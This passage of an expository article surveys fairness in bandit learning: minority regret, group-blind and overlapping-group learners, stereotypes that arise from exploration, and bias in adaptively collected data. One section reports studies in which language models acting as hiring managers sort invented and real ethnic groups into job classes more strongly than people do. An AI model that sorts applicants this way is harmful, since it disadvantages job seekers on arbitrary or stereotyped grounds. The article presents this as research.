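LinUCB adds a larger bonus to the bridge with fewer observations. When the majority is present, that is the bottom bridge, so LinUCB tends to send minority drivers with a choice there. When the minority uses the app alone, the top bridge has fewer observations, so LinUCB tends to send these drivers to the top. If the top bridge is slightly better, the majority's presence raises the minority's regret from a constant to order √T. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence lowers the minority's regret by a similar amount.

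Changing the algorithm doesn't solve the problem. Raghavan and colleagues set the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, which is too small to detect reliably within T rounds. They prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the results with and without the majority.

However, the harm in this example is tiny. With a million users, about 2,500 have a choice, and each loses at most 0.001 of a successful trip by taking the wrong bridge, for a total of at most 2.5 trips.

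Baek and Farias reply that the example depends on a fixed time horizon T, because the difference between the bridges shrinks as T grows. If the difference stays fixed and T goes to infinity, the app eventually learns which bridge is better from the many drivers who have no choice. The majority can then only help the minority. Baek and Farias acknowledge that the majority may do harm early on, but their measure treats any loss that grows more slowly than log T as insignificant.

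This solves the problem for a permanent service but not for a short one. Suppose the top bridge succeeds 5 percentage points more often, and the app uses UCB1 for 100,000 users. The bottom bridge's bonus stays more than 5 points larger throughout, so, apart from chance variation, all of the roughly 250 drivers with a choice take the worse bridge. Together they lose about 12 successful trips. If the minority had used the app alone, most of them would have taken the better bridge. With a million users, UCB1 would correct itself after about 130,000. A clinical trial or seasonal campaign may end before then, and a later correction doesn't help people who have already been served.

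Varied data can remove the problem. Raghavan and colleagues add a little random noise to every feature of every option and use a greedy algorithm that updates its estimates in batches. Averaged over the possible problems, the minority's regret is almost as low as under any other algorithm, whether it learns from everyone or only from the minority. But the two bridges have no such variation. Most drivers can reach only one of them, and data about one bridge reveals nothing about the other.

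Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, offer an alternative to bargaining that works for a fixed number of rounds. They minimise the regret of whichever group has the most, so they don't need to calculate the disagreement point, which is what each group would have lost alone. Baek and Farias regard defining this point as one of the main difficulties in adapting their bargaining method to short periods.

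Blanchard and Goyal's algorithm, Col-UCB, lists the arms that could still be the best for some group. It spreads the tests so that each of these arms gets as many as possible, while limiting each group's estimated loss in each round. The limit shrinks as the estimates improve, so a group rarely tests an arm that looks very bad for it. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee the worst-off group lower regret.

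How much a group gains from sharing depends on how much the groups' sets of arms overlap. If all G groups have the same k arms, the regret of the worst-off group over T rounds falls from order √(kT) to order √(kT/G), so sharing among four groups halves it. If the sets overlap only partly, the guarantee may hardly improve until the average number of groups per arm exceeds about √T, which is 100 groups for 10,000 rounds.

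### Learning without knowing the group

So far, the algorithm has been given each person's group. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) proves that without any information about the current user, total regret grows in proportion to T whenever the best recommendation for the whole population is not the best for at least one group.

If a policy's choice can't depend on who arrives, its expected reward in any round is at most that of the best single recommendation for everyone. A group-aware policy could do better by a fixed amount in every round, no matter how long the group-blind policy runs. For example, if two thirds of users like only one item and one third like only another, a platform that shows one item at a time and can't tell them apart loses at least a third of the attainable reward.

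In the health app, message 1 works for 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64% of all arrivals and message 2 for 52%, so a group-blind learner settles on message 1 and group B's success rate stays at about 0.4. Each reminder to group B loses 0.2 doses, which adds up to about 400 over 10,000 arrivals. The group-aware app in the previous section lost 12. Group B's success rate is highest at the start, at 0.5, when the app tries both messages equally often, and falls to 0.4 as the app learns.

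In *Ethical Bandits*, Rombach, Liberali and Li (2025) report a similar loss in a simulation based on clicks on Yahoo's front page. They split users into a majority (71%), an intermediate group (16%) and a minority (12%), using a feature related to age or gender. Each algorithm they tested chose articles for 500,000 simulated visits. In the last tenth of these visits, a Thompson sampling algorithm that was given each visitor's group scored 0.99 for both the majority and the minority on a standardised scale of reader benefit. A Thompson sampling algorithm without this information scored 0.98 for the majority and 0.46 for the minority.

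The reward gap in clicks would not reveal this loss. Based on the reported totals, the minority clicked in about 5.7% of its visits under the group-blind algorithm and the majority in 4.9%, so the minority appears slightly ahead. But the minority would have clicked in about 10.7% of its visits if the algorithm had had access to each visitor's group.

Rombach and colleagues conclude that privacy rules can hurt the groups they are meant to protect if they stop a company from using sensitive data such as ethnicity. However, an algorithm without group labels doesn't necessarily have linear regret. In Ling and Ziani's model, a group-blind policy has no information about the current user, but an app that can't record a person's group may still have data on their working hours or past responses, which might be enough to choose the right message.

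### The cost of belonging to a small group

Knowing the group makes learning possible, but a small group supplies data slowly. Ling and Ziani prove that for any algorithm, there is a problem in which a group with share α of arrivals has a regret of at least

√(αT) / (16e),

where e is about 2.718 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their proof uses two versions of a problem that differ only in how much this group likes one item. The algorithm can tell them apart only when a member of the group arrives and sees that item, which happens at most αT times on average.

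A larger group has a higher minimum in total but a lower one per person. The group makes αT visits on average, so dividing by this number gives

1 / (16e × √(αT)).

A group with 20% of arrivals therefore has twice the minimum loss per person of a group with 80%, because √(0.8/0.2) = 2. Over 10,000 arrivals, the minimum is only about one lost dose in 2,000 reminders for the smaller group and two in 8,000 for the larger one. The bound is more useful for showing how losses depend on group size than for estimating the losses themselves.

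The difference per person can also be more than twofold. In the health app, both groups need roughly the same number of tests to find the right message, so the loss per reminder is about four times as large in group B. The ratio in Ling and Ziani's bound is only two because the bound compares each group's hardest problem, and the arms differ more in a small group's hardest problem.

The bargaining solution doesn't correct for group size. In the long run, the number of tests a group needs hardly depends on how many members it has, so Baek and Farias's formulas don't include the arrival shares. If West treated only 20% of the patients, it would still do a quarter of the tests of drug 1. Its total regret would be less than half of East's, but its regret per patient would be almost twice as high.

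Small groups can do better than these calculations suggest if their members respond much like everyone else, because an algorithm can then learn about them from other people's data. The lower bound comes from problems in which this is impossible.

### People who belong to several groups

Most people belong to several groups at once, for example by age, region and gender. In 2019, Avrim Blum and Thodoris Lykouris introduced the problem of keeping regret low for every group when groups overlap. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (2023) gives a method that is fast enough to run with many groups. It combines one learner per group, but it needs outcomes that show how well each learner's suggestion would have worked, whereas a recommender system gets ratings only for the items it showed.

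Ling and Ziani adapt the idea to this limited feedback. They compare each group's results with the best fixed set of recommendations for the whole group, instead of the best choice for each member. Group regret can then be negative. For example, the app that has data on who in group B works nights succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the best single message, so group B's regret is −0.2 per reminder.

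The experiments test three group-aware algorithms. Intersection-Fitting keeps a separate UCB learner for each exact combination of groups. It eventually learns what users in every combination like, but eight groups can form up to 256 combinations, and rare ones have little data. Inner–Outer UCB keeps one learner per group and uses the most promising list of items from any of the user's groups. Group–Item UCB also learns by group but can combine items from several lists.

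One set of simulations used the actual membership of eight Goodreads book clubs but invented the clubs' tastes, and each reader's taste was the average of their clubs' tastes. The other used average ratings from BoardGameGeek users interested in nine types of game, and left out games that almost everyone liked. Each catalogue had 15 items. The table gives the average regret for a combination of groups after 200,000 rounds for books and 10 million for games.

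| | Group-blind | Intersection-Fitting | Inner–Outer | Group–Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, one shown | 728 | 514 | 44 | 44 |
| Books, five shown | 2,250 | 615 | 1,097 | 13 |
| Games, one shown | 89,014 | 36,948 | 61,128 | 61,128 |
| Games, five shown | 212,756 | 33,921 | 79,981 | 74,248 |

Learning by group works very well for the books, where Ling and Ziani built the tastes so that clubs predict them. Inner–Outer does less well when it shows five books, probably because it must take all five from one group's list. For the games, a combination's tastes can differ from those of every group it belongs to, and separate learners do best. With 72 games and one recommendation at a time, learning by group had slightly higher average regret than ignoring groups, about 317,000 against 306,000.

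A small example shows how learning by group can fail. Suppose 80% of users are only in group A, 10% are only in group B, and 10% are in both. The first item is worth 1 to users only in group A and 0 to everyone else. The second is worth 0.6 to users only in group B, 0.5 to users in both groups, and 0 to users only in group A.

Group A's learner gets most of its data from people who belong only to group A, so it rates the first item very highly. People who belong to both groups then keep getting that item, even though they don't want it. Group B as a whole averages at most 0.30 in the long run, while showing all its members the second item would give 0.55. Ling and Ziani prove that both algorithms that learn by group have linear regret for group B in this case, even though they know which groups each person belongs to.

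### No regret and poor results

Group regret compares a group only with its own best arm, so it can be zero even if that arm is poor. If the health app's designers withdrew message 2, group B would have zero regret even though its success rate would be 0.4.

A company can therefore reduce group regret without helping anyone. Withdrawing message 2 from the group-blind app reduces group B's regret to zero, but hardly any patient notices a difference because the app was already sending message 1 almost every time. Adding a better option can increase regret. If someone wrote a message that worked for 70% of group B but the app kept sending message 2, the group's regret would rise from zero to 0.1 per reminder, although its members would be no worse off.

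Baek and Farias deliberately leave this problem out. They acknowledge that unequal access to arms may be unfair, but point out that it would remain even if everyone already knew how good each arm was, so learning doesn't cause it. Leaving it out is sensible for someone designing an algorithm, who may have no control over which drugs a hospital stocks. For the patients, though, access can matter more than exploration. Once the algorithm has learned which drugs are best, East's patients still average 0.5 and West's 0.7, however fairly the hospitals divided the tests. Auditors therefore need to report each group's attainable reward separately from its regret, as the split of the reward gap does, and ask who chose the arms.

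## Group differences that learning itself creates

The hospitals' patients received worse treatment while the algorithm learned about a real difference, since drug 1 was worse than the alternatives. But an algorithm can also come to treat groups very differently when they don't differ. If candidates from four groups all succeed equally often, every way of choosing among them has zero regret. An algorithm that looks for the best group will still tend to settle on one, and it will underestimate the success rates of the groups it rarely chooses.

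### How an early success grows

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths demonstrate this with Thompson sampling in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*. Each group is an arm with the same success rate, 0.9, which the learner doesn't know. The learner starts with a Beta(1,1) prior for each group, which treats all success rates as equally plausible, so its first estimate for every group is 0.5.

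In the first round, each group has a 25% chance of having the highest draw. Suppose the learner picks someone from the red group and the interaction succeeds. Red's distribution becomes Beta(2,1) and its estimate rises to 0.67, while the others stay at 0.5. Red's chance of being picked next is now 40%, and each of the others has 20%. After a second success, Red's estimate is 0.75 and its chance is 50%. In general, after n successes in a row for Red and no tries for the other three groups, the chance of picking Red again is

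(n + 1) / (n + 4).

After ten successes, that is 79%. The other groups are just as good, but the learner still estimates them at 0.5 and has little reason to gather more data on them.

A first failure turns Beta(1,1) into Beta(1,2), which lowers the group's estimate to 0.33 and its chance of being picked next from 25% to 10%. One first try in ten will fail. If Red then succeeds ten times in a row, the group that failed once has about a 1% chance of being picked in the next round. Its estimate can't recover until the learner picks it again.

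If every interaction succeeded, this process would be identical to a standard probability model called Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one ball in each of four colours. Each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. Over 40 draws, the most frequent colour comes up 21 times on average and the others 11, 6 and 2 times. The shares eventually settle at values that depend on the early draws, with no tendency to become equal. Thompson sampling would still eventually correct its false ranking of the groups, because every colour keeps being drawn and the estimates become equal.

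Bai and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 40 rounds each in which every group had a success rate of 0.9. Thompson sampling concentrated on one group and rated it above the rest. Random selection chose all groups equally often and gave more accurate estimates. When the true rates were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, Thompson sampling mostly chose the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately. Starting one group at Beta(10,1), as if it already had nine successes, made the algorithm concentrate on one group sooner.

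A better algorithm would not avoid the problem. Bai and colleagues also calculated the optimal strategy for a game of fixed length, and it behaved consistently with their results. An algorithm designed to maximise successes would not achieve more of them by discovering that the neglected groups are equally good.

The size of the error depends on the starting estimate. A group that the learner tries exactly twice has an average estimate of 0.7, because two results can't move it far from the starting estimate of 0.5. A learner that started at 0.9 would have roughly correct estimates for groups it had never tried.

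### The Toma City experiments

To test whether people behave like this, Bai and colleagues had participants run a small business in Toma City, an invented place with four groups called the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, participants picked a person from one of the groups to help them, and they earned one cent if that person helped. Afterwards they estimated how many times out of 100 working with each group would earn them a point.

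The first experiment had 399 participants in eight conditions. The main comparison concerned 100 people for whom all groups helped 90% of the time and who had read nothing about the groups beforehand. Of these, 55 chose their own partners and 45 met partners whom the program had picked at random. The random partners came from each group 10 times. The people who chose for themselves picked the group they rated best 22 times on average, and the others 10, 7 and 5 times. (These averages add up to 44 although there were 40 rounds, so they can't all be exact.)

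The second experiment repeated the comparison with 2,005 participants and added two conditions to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of what people saw. In one, participants watched a recording of another player's choices and outcomes. In the other, they saw the same choices in the same order, but with the outcomes shuffled. The correct estimate was 90 for every group in all of these conditions.

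| Condition | Estimates, from best-rated to worst-rated group |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1, chose partners | 86, 67, 57, 42 |
| Experiment 1, random partners | 93, 88, 83, 76 |
| Experiment 2, chose partners | 84, 72, 62, 52 |
| Experiment 2, watched another player's game | 89, 75, 65, 54 |
| Experiment 2, watched with outcomes shuffled | 91, 79, 70, 59 |
| Experiment 2, random partners | 90, 84, 77, 68 |

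Even people with random partners saw differences between groups, as expected from ranking noisy estimates. With ten outcomes per group and a success rate of 90%, chance alone produces a gap of about 18 points between the luckiest and unluckiest groups. The gaps in the two random conditions were 17 and 22 points. Among people who chose their own partners, the gaps were 44 and 32 points, mainly because they gave the neglected groups low ratings.

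Bai and colleagues measure the spread of each person's four estimates by their standard deviation. Choosing partners rather than meeting them at random raised the standard deviation by 11.4 points in the first experiment but only 4.1 in the second. The second experiment is the better guide to the size of the effect because it had about ten times as many people per condition.

The watchers made no choices themselves, but seeing the uneven sample was enough to mislead them. Their estimates were, if anything, slightly further apart than those of the players they watched, which Bai and colleagues had not expected. Shuffling the outcomes reduced the differences a little, as the model predicts, because the successes and failures no longer came in the order that had led to the choices.

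Each participant's favourite depended on luck, so one person might prefer the Tufa and the next the Weki. Across thousands of independent participants, these errors need not disadvantage any one group. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain a stereotype shared by a whole society, and suggest that people might pass their impressions on to each other. A single algorithm that makes all of a company's decisions can disadvantage a group without this sharing, because its arbitrary favourite affects every applicant.

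### Employers who learn from the same records

Statistical discrimination is economists' term for judging individuals by beliefs about their group. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), Komiyama and Noda model it as a bandit problem in which the candidates are the arms. In each round one firm hires one worker, and later firms learn from the results. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains their main result, perpetual underestimation, in which firms hire few people from a group they underrate and so rarely discover their mistake.

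Suppose that 60 of the first 100 workers hired from a majority group succeeded, and 2 of the first 5 from a minority group. The minority's true success rate is 80%, but only 40% of its hires have succeeded. Each new firm has one vacancy and wants the best worker, so it hires from the majority. It loses 0.2 successes on average, and the minority's record never changes. No firm explores, because it would expect a worse hire and later firms would get most of the benefit. Thompson sampling would occasionally return to the minority group because its draws are random.

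Firms that overrate a group hire its members and discover the mistake, so only underestimates persist. These are more likely for a group with a short record. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance that fewer than 60% of hires succeed is about 6% with 5 hires and less than one in a thousand with 50.

In Toma City, favouring one group did not hurt the player's results, because all four groups were equally good. Komiyama and Noda show that perpetual underestimation can be inefficient as well as unfair, since employers may keep passing over better workers. The same survey describes a related model by Che, Kim and Zhong, in which users of a market learn from each other's ratings and recommendations. Society can get stuck in a "learning trap", in which people avoid a group and so learn little about its quality.

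### Language models as hiring managers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also learn from results within a conversation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave them a hiring game with vacancies in 20 occupations. The occupations fall into four classes according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors are seen as high on both, lawyers as high only on competence, childcare aides as high only on warmth, and janitors as low on both. In each of 40 rounds, the model sees one vacancy and one applicant from each of four groups of applicants. It picks an applicant, learns whether they succeeded, and aims for as many successes as possible. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

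The game makes sorting possible as well as favouritism. After one Tufa succeeds as a doctor and one Weki as a janitor, the model can go on hiring Tufas as doctors and Wekis as janitors. Wu and colleagues measure this with a stratification index. For each group, they take the share p of its hires that fall into each job class and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is 2 if the group's jobs are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one class. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, so it runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete sorting.

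| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because ten or so jobs per group rarely spread out evenly. The human score comes from 200 people who played the same game in an earlier psychology study. It is equivalent to each group having about 77% of its jobs in one class and the rest spread evenly. The models' average corresponds to about 90%, and o3's score to about 98%. The models' average score is 65% higher than the human score, and almost twice as high after subtracting the random-assignment score from both.

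The other leading models in the test were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o. Each model played 30 games per type of prompt. Wu and colleagues also tested older or smaller models from the same families, which generally sorted less. Claude 3 Haiku's index was less than an eighth of Claude Sonnet 4's, at or below the level of random assignment. Yet the newer models do better on BBQ, a common test for familiar stereotypes in answers to single questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw stronger conclusions from a few past results, which helps with most tasks but leads them to explore too little in this one.

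The researchers have since tested newer models. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* (July 2026) names GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest at the time of testing. It reports that newer models again sorted more than their predecessors and that the models' overall score was 65% higher than the human score, but it doesn't give separate scores for these three.

The instructions may encourage sorting because they list the occupations class by class and mention that jobs may require different kinds of skills, and the model's only information about an applicant is their group. The comparison with people is still informative because Wu and colleagues took the materials from the human experiments. An employer's real instructions could also easily contain similar hints.

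### New biases or old associations

To test whether a model sorts the groups by something it associated with their names before the game began, Wu and colleagues measure how much a group's mix of jobs varies between games. Their group assignment stochasticity index compares the same group's distribution of jobs in every pair of games. It is 0 if the distributions are always identical and 1 if they never overlap. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so both mostly produced different patterns in different games, which suggests that the patterns came from early luck.

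These figures are harder to interpret for models that sort almost completely. If every game put each group into one job class at random, two games would agree a quarter of the time, and the index would be 0.75. The index was lower for o3 (0.48) and for Claude Sonnet 4 with direct answers (0.30), so some of their sorting seems to have recurred from game to game.

In a second check, which supports the same conclusion, Wu and colleagues asked the models to fill a single vacancy with no history, 400 times for each model and type of prompt, and calculated one stratification index over all 400 choices. The highest values were 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.19 for Qwen 2.5 72B, both with direct answers. Chance alone would produce only about 0.02 with 400 choices spread evenly over the groups. Wu and colleagues consider the values low because they compare them with a random baseline of 0.25, which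 comes from games with only 40 choices. So some models had initial leanings, although these were much weaker than the sorting in the full games. Most values for models that reasoned before answering were close to what chance would produce.

When Wu and colleagues used real labels (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and occupations stereotypically associated with them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted heavily, with indices between 1.21 and 1.52. This time the variation between games was only 0.14 to 0.30. The models were mostly repeating existing stereotypes, which a test with invented groups can't detect, so the two kinds of bias need separate tests.

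### Which remedies reduced the sorting

Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the index for most of them, but often by too little to be statistically significant. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, had no significant effect on three of the four models tested. It lowered the index of the fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, to 0.91, still above the human level. A model that assigns one answer a very high probability will still give it almost every time, so more random wording doesn't necessarily mean more exploration.

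Changing the success rate had a larger effect. When applicants succeeded only 10% of the time, GPT-4o came close to random assignment. This fits Thompson sampling, where a failure pushes the learner toward other groups. But an employer can't realistically arrange for most new workers to fail. Wu and colleagues then set each job's success rate to GPT-4o's own estimate of a realistic rate, which ranged from 6% to 87%. The index rose to 0.82 for direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning.

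They also tried four changes to the instructions. They told the models to be fair, listed equality and fairness among the model's own values, or described the city as one that values diversity. These sometimes helped, but far less than the fourth change, in which the mayor pays a diversity bonus on top of the point for a successful hire. The bonus is

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that group in that class of jobs).

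The first Tufa in a class of jobs earns a bonus of 1, the same as a success, and the fifth earns 0.2. With this bonus, almost all models had a lower index than both random assignment and people offered the same bonus, but Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased.

The bonus gave the models a substantial incentive to spread jobs across groups. Each job class has ten vacancies per game. Filling all ten from a single group gives a total bonus of about 2.9, while spreading them as evenly as possible over four groups gives about 6.7. Across the four job classes, spreading the jobs adds 15 points, compared with 36 expected points from successful hires. The result shows that the models can spread jobs evenly if the objective rewards it, but not that they had become better at recognising that the groups were equal.

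### Exploration bonuses for job applicants

An employer can also design the algorithm itself to encourage exploration, without paying anyone for variety. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this on records of applications for professional services jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. The firm rejected about 95% of applicants from their CVs alone. The algorithms chose whom to invite to a first interview, and an invitation counted as a success if the applicant received and accepted a job offer.

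Most screening software uses supervised learning. It learns from past applicants which features predict success and selects the people with the highest predictions. Li, Raymond and Bergman compared this approach with a contextual bandit that follows an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to predictions that are more uncertain. According to the trade publication HR Dive, applicants could receive a higher bonus for an unusual college major, a different region or an uncommon work history.

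Suppose a group with n earlier observations gets the simplified bonus α/√(1 + n), with α = 0.4. A familiar type of applicant with a predicted success rate of 0.15 and 1,599 past interviews scores 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16. An unfamiliar type with a predicted rate of 0.10 and 15 past interviews scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and gets the interview. If that prediction stays at 0.10, the familiar type scores higher again after 29 more interviews with the unfamiliar type. If the unfamiliar applicants do better than predicted, they keep being invited because of their results. A guaranteed minimum share, by contrast, applies however much the employer has learned.

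Both kinds of algorithm selected applicants with higher hiring rates than those the firm had chosen itself. But Li, Raymond and Bergman report that the bandit selected a more diverse group than the firm did, while supervised learning selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Bandit algorithms also learned more effectively about simulated changes in applicants' chances of being hired. The results indicate that a firm can select better candidates and a more diverse pool at the same time, at least when its current practice explores too little.

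Unlike the two Toma City games, this evidence comes from a real employer and uses the candidates' actual features. It has two weaknesses as a measure of fairness. Success is measured by whether the firm makes an offer, so any bias in its interviews also affects that measure. And because outcomes are missing for applicants the firm never interviewed, a problem known as selective labels, the researchers had to estimate how many of them would have succeeded.

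### Equal success per hire, unequal hiring

If success rates are identical, the cumulative mean reward per hired person has no true gap between the groups, however unequal the hiring is. Suppose each of 40 vacancies attracts one applicant from each of four groups, all with a 90% chance of success, and a learner makes these choices:

| | Hires | Expected success per hire | Hires per applicant | Expected successes per applicant |
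|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 22 | 0.90 | 55% | 0.50 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 25% | 0.23 |
| Group 3 | 5 | 0.90 | 12.5% | 0.11 |
| Group 4 | 3 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 0.07 |

An applicant from group 1 is more than seven times as likely to be hired as one from group 4, but an auditor who measured only success per hire or regret would find nothing wrong. Success per hire misses the gap because it is averaged only over people who were hired. To detect it, an auditor also has to record who applied and calculate each group's selection share.

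The average for a neglected group is also very noisy. With three hires, group 4's recorded success rate is 100% in 73% of cases and at most 67% in the rest. A manager who sees one of these lower rates will find that it seems to justify hiring so few people from that group.

When the jobs differ, selection shares are not enough to measure group fairness either. Suppose each group gets ten of the 40 jobs, but one group gets all the doctor-like jobs and another gets all the janitor-like jobs. Success per hire and selection shares are then equal across groups, but the stratification index is at its maximum of 2.

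The index also can't detect when a group is shut out of hiring. If group 1 got all 40 jobs, its hires would be spread evenly over the four classes, and its entropy would be 2. The other groups would have no hires to measure, so an index weighted by hires would be 0. The index also doesn't account for which jobs are better paid or more respected. An auditor of a hiring system therefore needs all three figures (success per hire, hires per applicant, and the distribution of each group's hires over jobs) and must judge separately which jobs people want.

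### When the groups do differ

In real life, groups may differ in education, experience or other things that matter for a job. An employer who hires more people from one group may have learned of a real difference, and forcing equal shares could put people in jobs where they are less likely to succeed. This is a serious objection to treating every unequal allocation as a mistake.

Wu and colleagues assume that groups have equal success rates. They acknowledge that enforcing diversity can lower the number of successes if the rates differ because of something like education. In another experiment, they made each group best suited to one class of jobs. The diversity bonus then penalised correct choices and could reduce the success rate. They conclude that the bonus is useful for studying how sorting arises but is limited as a general remedy, because an employer often doesn't know in advance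 whether the groups differ.

A learner also has to find the true differences between groups, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't. Wu and colleagues set the four groups' success rates in each class of jobs at 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, with a different group best in each class. After 40 rounds, they asked the models which group was most likely to succeed. The models named the best group 26% of the time, about what guessing would give (25%), and the worst group 23% of the time. Hiring based on these answers would succeed about 83% of the time, compared with 82.5% for random hiring and 90% for always choosing the best group for each class. Doubling the rounds to 80 didn't help.

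Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to explore, but the test was too short for any learner to compare the groups reliably. A game of 40 rounds has ten vacancies in each class, and distinguishing a success rate of 0.90 from one of 0.75 with reasonable confidence takes about 50 hires from each group. The models could still have accounted for the uncertainty in their estimates. The possibility of true differences doesn't justify confident sorting on so little evidence.

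If the relevant differences lie in observable features, the employer can use those features instead of the group. Wu and colleagues tested this with a task in which models chose refugees from four ethnic groups for places in Canadian cities. Telling the models each person's age lowered the stratification index by 0.43 on average, telling them education lowered it by 0.59, and telling them both lowered it by 0.70. Most models then came close to random assignment by ethnicity, but the index stayed at about 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

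Relevance explains only part of this effect. Hair colour lowered the index by 0.25, and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.44, about as much as age did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the models something other than ethnicity to base conclusions on. If so, they would still be overgeneralizing from a few early results, which would harm people with certain tattoos.

Bai and colleagues chose identical groups to show that false differences can arise without true ones. When the groups were unequal, with success rates ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, both the algorithm and the participants usually found the best group, but the participants still had inaccurate impressions of the groups they met least. A learner can therefore identify the best group but misjudge how much worse the others are, which matters if someone later uses those estimates for a different decision.

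## Estimating group gaps from data the algorithm chose

A bandit algorithm's log lists each person's group, the arm they received and their reward. Some of the averages auditors can calculate from it are wrong in a predictable direction because the algorithm used earlier rewards to decide which arms to try again.

### Three quantities in one log

An auditor may want to know how much reward a group has received, how well the current policy serves it, or how well each arm works for it. In the late repair, group B got message 1 in its first 1,800 reminders and message 2 in the next 200. The expected reward for this group is 0.40 from message 1 and 0.60 from message 2, so its expected cumulative mean reward is 0.42. But its expected reward under the current policy is 0.60, so using 0.42 to predict the next group B patient's response would give an estimate 18 percentage points too low.

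The cumulative mean is an exact record of the rewards a group received. It is also an unbiased estimate of how good the group's messages were, meaning their average probability of success. To see why, let Yₜ be the reward in round t and μₜ the success probability of the message sent. However the algorithm picked that message, Yₜ − μₜ has an expected value of zero once the choice is made. If the number of rounds n(g) that serve group g doesn't depend on past rewards, it follows that

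E[(1/n(g)) × Σ (Yₜ − μₜ)] = 0.

This can fail if people react to their rewards. Suppose there is only one message, which works half the time. Patients delete the app if their first reminder fails, and the rest get a second reminder. Half of the patients then have a success rate of 0, and the other half have an average success rate of 0.75, so the mean over patients is 0.375 instead of 0.5. Pooling all reminders largely removes this bias in a big group, but averaging each patient's success rate does not.

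### Why arm averages come out too low

The averages for individual arms are biased even if nobody leaves. Suppose two arms each succeed half the time. An algorithm tries each once and then tries the better one again, breaking ties at random. The four possible starts are equally likely:

| First result of arm 1 / arm 2 | Third try | Arm 1's expected average |
|---|---|---|
| Success / success | Either arm | 0.875 |
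| Success / failure | Arm 1 | 0.75 |
| Failure / success | Arm 2 | 0 |
| Failure / failure | Either arm | 0.125 |

Arm 1's expected average is 1.75/4 = 0.4375, although its true success rate is 0.5. After a lucky start, the arm tends to get another try, which pulls its average back towards 0.5. After an unlucky start, it often isn't tried again, so its average stays low. The same is true of arm 2. The average of all three rewards still has an expected value of 0.5, because the algorithm always makes three tries. The bias comes from dividing an arm's total reward by its number of tries, which depends on its results.

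*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves this more generally. At any fixed time, an arm's expected average is at most its true mean if the algorithm meets two conditions. Raising an arm's average must never make the algorithm less likely to choose that arm, all else being equal. And when the algorithm does not choose an arm, that arm's results must not affect which other arm it picks. Greedy algorithms and common versions of UCB and Thompson sampling meet both conditions.

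Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the bias:

bias = −Cov(arm's average, number of tries) / E[number of tries].

In the example, the covariance is 0.09375 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, which gives −0.0625.

They also object to the title of the paper by Nie and colleagues, because the bias can be positive when the results determine when to stop or which arm to report. If an auditor keeps trying an arm that works half the time and stops at the first success, the expected average is about 0.69 rather than 0.5. Picking the most striking result has a similar effect. Among ten independent estimates whose true values are all zero, the largest is on average about 1.5 standard errors above zero, so an auditor who searches ten subgroups for the largest gap will usually find an apparent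 gap even if none exists.

The downward bias can differ between groups and so distort comparisons between them. Nie and colleagues derive exact formulas for the three-try example when ties go to arm 1. For the health app, with three reminders in each group, these formulas give message 1 an expected average of 0.648 in group A and 0.328 in group B. The apparent difference is 0.32, but the true difference is 0.30. The formulas also show that the better arm can have the larger bias, as message 1 does in group A.

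More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) simulates a trial of two equally good arms. The first half splits people evenly between the arms, and the second half assigns 90% of them to whichever arm looks better. With a million observations, the bias is tiny in absolute terms but still noticeable relative to the random error.

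### Reweighting by the chance of each choice

Inverse-propensity weighting removes the bias by giving more weight to results that the algorithm was unlikely to collect. Let eₜ(a) be the probability with which the algorithm chose arm a in round t, given the person's context and everything it had seen so far. To estimate what a policy π would be worth to group g, an auditor calculates

V̂(g, π) = (1/n(g)) × Σ [π(aₜ | xₜ) / eₜ(aₜ)] × Yₜ,

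where the sum covers the rounds that served group g. To estimate the value of a single arm, π always chooses that arm.

For example, if the app sends message 1 to members of group B with probability 0.1, each success with message 1 counts ten times. Out of 200 reminders, about 20 use message 1, and if 8 of those succeed, the estimate is 8 × 10/200 = 0.4. The estimate is unbiased because each reminder's result under message 1 enters the sum with probability 0.1 and counts ten times when it does, and because the auditor divides by all 200 reminders. The auditor makes a separate estimate for each group and takes the difference to get the gap under the policy.

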